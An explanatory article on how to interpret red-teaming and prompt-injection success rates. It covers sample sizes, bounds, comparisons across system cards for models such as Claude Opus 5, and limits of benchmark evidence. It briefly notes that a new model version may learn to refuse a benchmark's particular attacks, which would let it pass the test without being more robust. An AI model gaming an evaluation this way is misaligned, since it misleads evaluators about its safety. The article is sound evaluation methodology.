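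The number of independent trials may be much smaller than the number of messages. If a tester sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. Prompts written from the same template are not fully independent either. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, which would roughly double the bound.

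A developer should also report successes and trials in the same unit. Kaur describes an Anthropic model card for Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts led to at least one harmful reply. Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. The rate was 1.2% per prompt but could have been from 0.24% to 1.2% per reply.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a test with no harmful replies favors one harm rate over another twice as high. Zero harmful replies in 520 trials is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. To reach a ratio of ten with no harmful replies, a test needs 458 trials in the first case and 4,602 in the second.

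These numbers depend on comparing a rate with half that rate. If a 1% rate were compared with a rate of zero instead, 230 trials would be enough for a ratio of ten. But the required number of trials would still grow about tenfold each time the harm became ten times rarer. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can provide good evidence about common harms but not about very rare ones, for which developers need other kinds of evidence.

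Detecting an improvement takes more data than bounding one model's attack success rate. Kaur finds that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%. These figures assume that the two sets of results are independent, so a paired comparison on the same prompts could require fewer.

An attack can also succeed often and still be a poor test of whether a model is safe. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. An attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe model, so its failure is weaker evidence of safety. Researchers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the attack on models known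 to be unsafe, but Kaur says developers almost never report this.

### What a 2026 system card supports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports large improvements in resistance to prompt injection. The table gives the card's attack success rates within 15 attempts, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
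|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is the best supported. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5, both with one attempt (0.2%, compared with 0.5%) and with 15. The relative reduction was 64% with 15 attempts and 60% with one, but rounding alone means the one-attempt figure could be anywhere from 44% to 73%.

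The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. If the attacks are independent, the 3.5-point gain over Opus 4.8 is about 4.4 standard errors. But attacks in the same scenario may tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of about 0.1 within scenarios, the gain would be only about two standard errors, which is borderline significant. Pairing the two models' results by attack would probably make the estimate more precise, but this requires both models' results on each attack.

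The gaps between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and between the two OpenAI models, are too small to rank either pair on these figures. The gap between Opus 5 and other developers' models is far larger than sampling error is likely to explain. Anthropic helped develop the benchmark, though, so it would be worth having someone else repeat the comparison on new attacks. Opus 5's tenfold advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol applies only to 15 attempts and might be larger or smaller with 100.

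Opus 5's 0.2% attack success rate isn't comparable with the 4.7% reported for Opus 4.5, because the two rates come from different sets of attacks. The new benchmark replaced an older one that had become too easy for Claude models.

The card reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the true attack success rate is 2.3%. This is a good result, but a true rate of 1% would produce it 27% of the time, so another model that also scored zero could be considerably more or less robust.

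Test conditions matter just as much when comparing results for one model. VentureBeat, citing an earlier card, reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. That reduction is a reasonable measure of what the safeguards add in this setting, whereas the gap between coding and computer use comes from different tasks and attacks.

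Developers' own figures are even harder to compare with one another. VentureBeat also compared what four developers published about prompt injection in the spring of 2026. These results cannot be converted into a ranking, because Anthropic gave success rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score on an internal test of known attacks, Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks.

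### Where a single success rate is still useful

A single success rate doesn't show how many attempts the attacker had, how serious the harm was or how often the judge was wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that such rates often don't support claims about which system is safer. Kaur accepts the criticism but argues that benchmarks still have value, because a well-described test can rule out a high harm rate for the attacks it covers.

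Success rates are most useful when a developer compares versions of one model in a fixed pipeline. If the requests, attacks, number of attempts, settings and judge stay the same, a rise from 2% to 10% is a good reason to investigate before release, even if the developer doesn't know the success rate among real attackers.

Even with a fixed pipeline, a comparison between two versions of a model can be misleading in two ways. The new version may write in a different style that changes the judge's errors, so people should label a random sample of replies from both versions, including some that the judge did not flag. The new version may also have learned during training to refuse the benchmark's particular attacks. Testing with attacks kept out of training would reveal this.

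Some red teaming doesn't need a success rate. One confirmed harmful reply is enough to show that a model can produce it, and a developer can start fixing the problem without knowing how often it happens.
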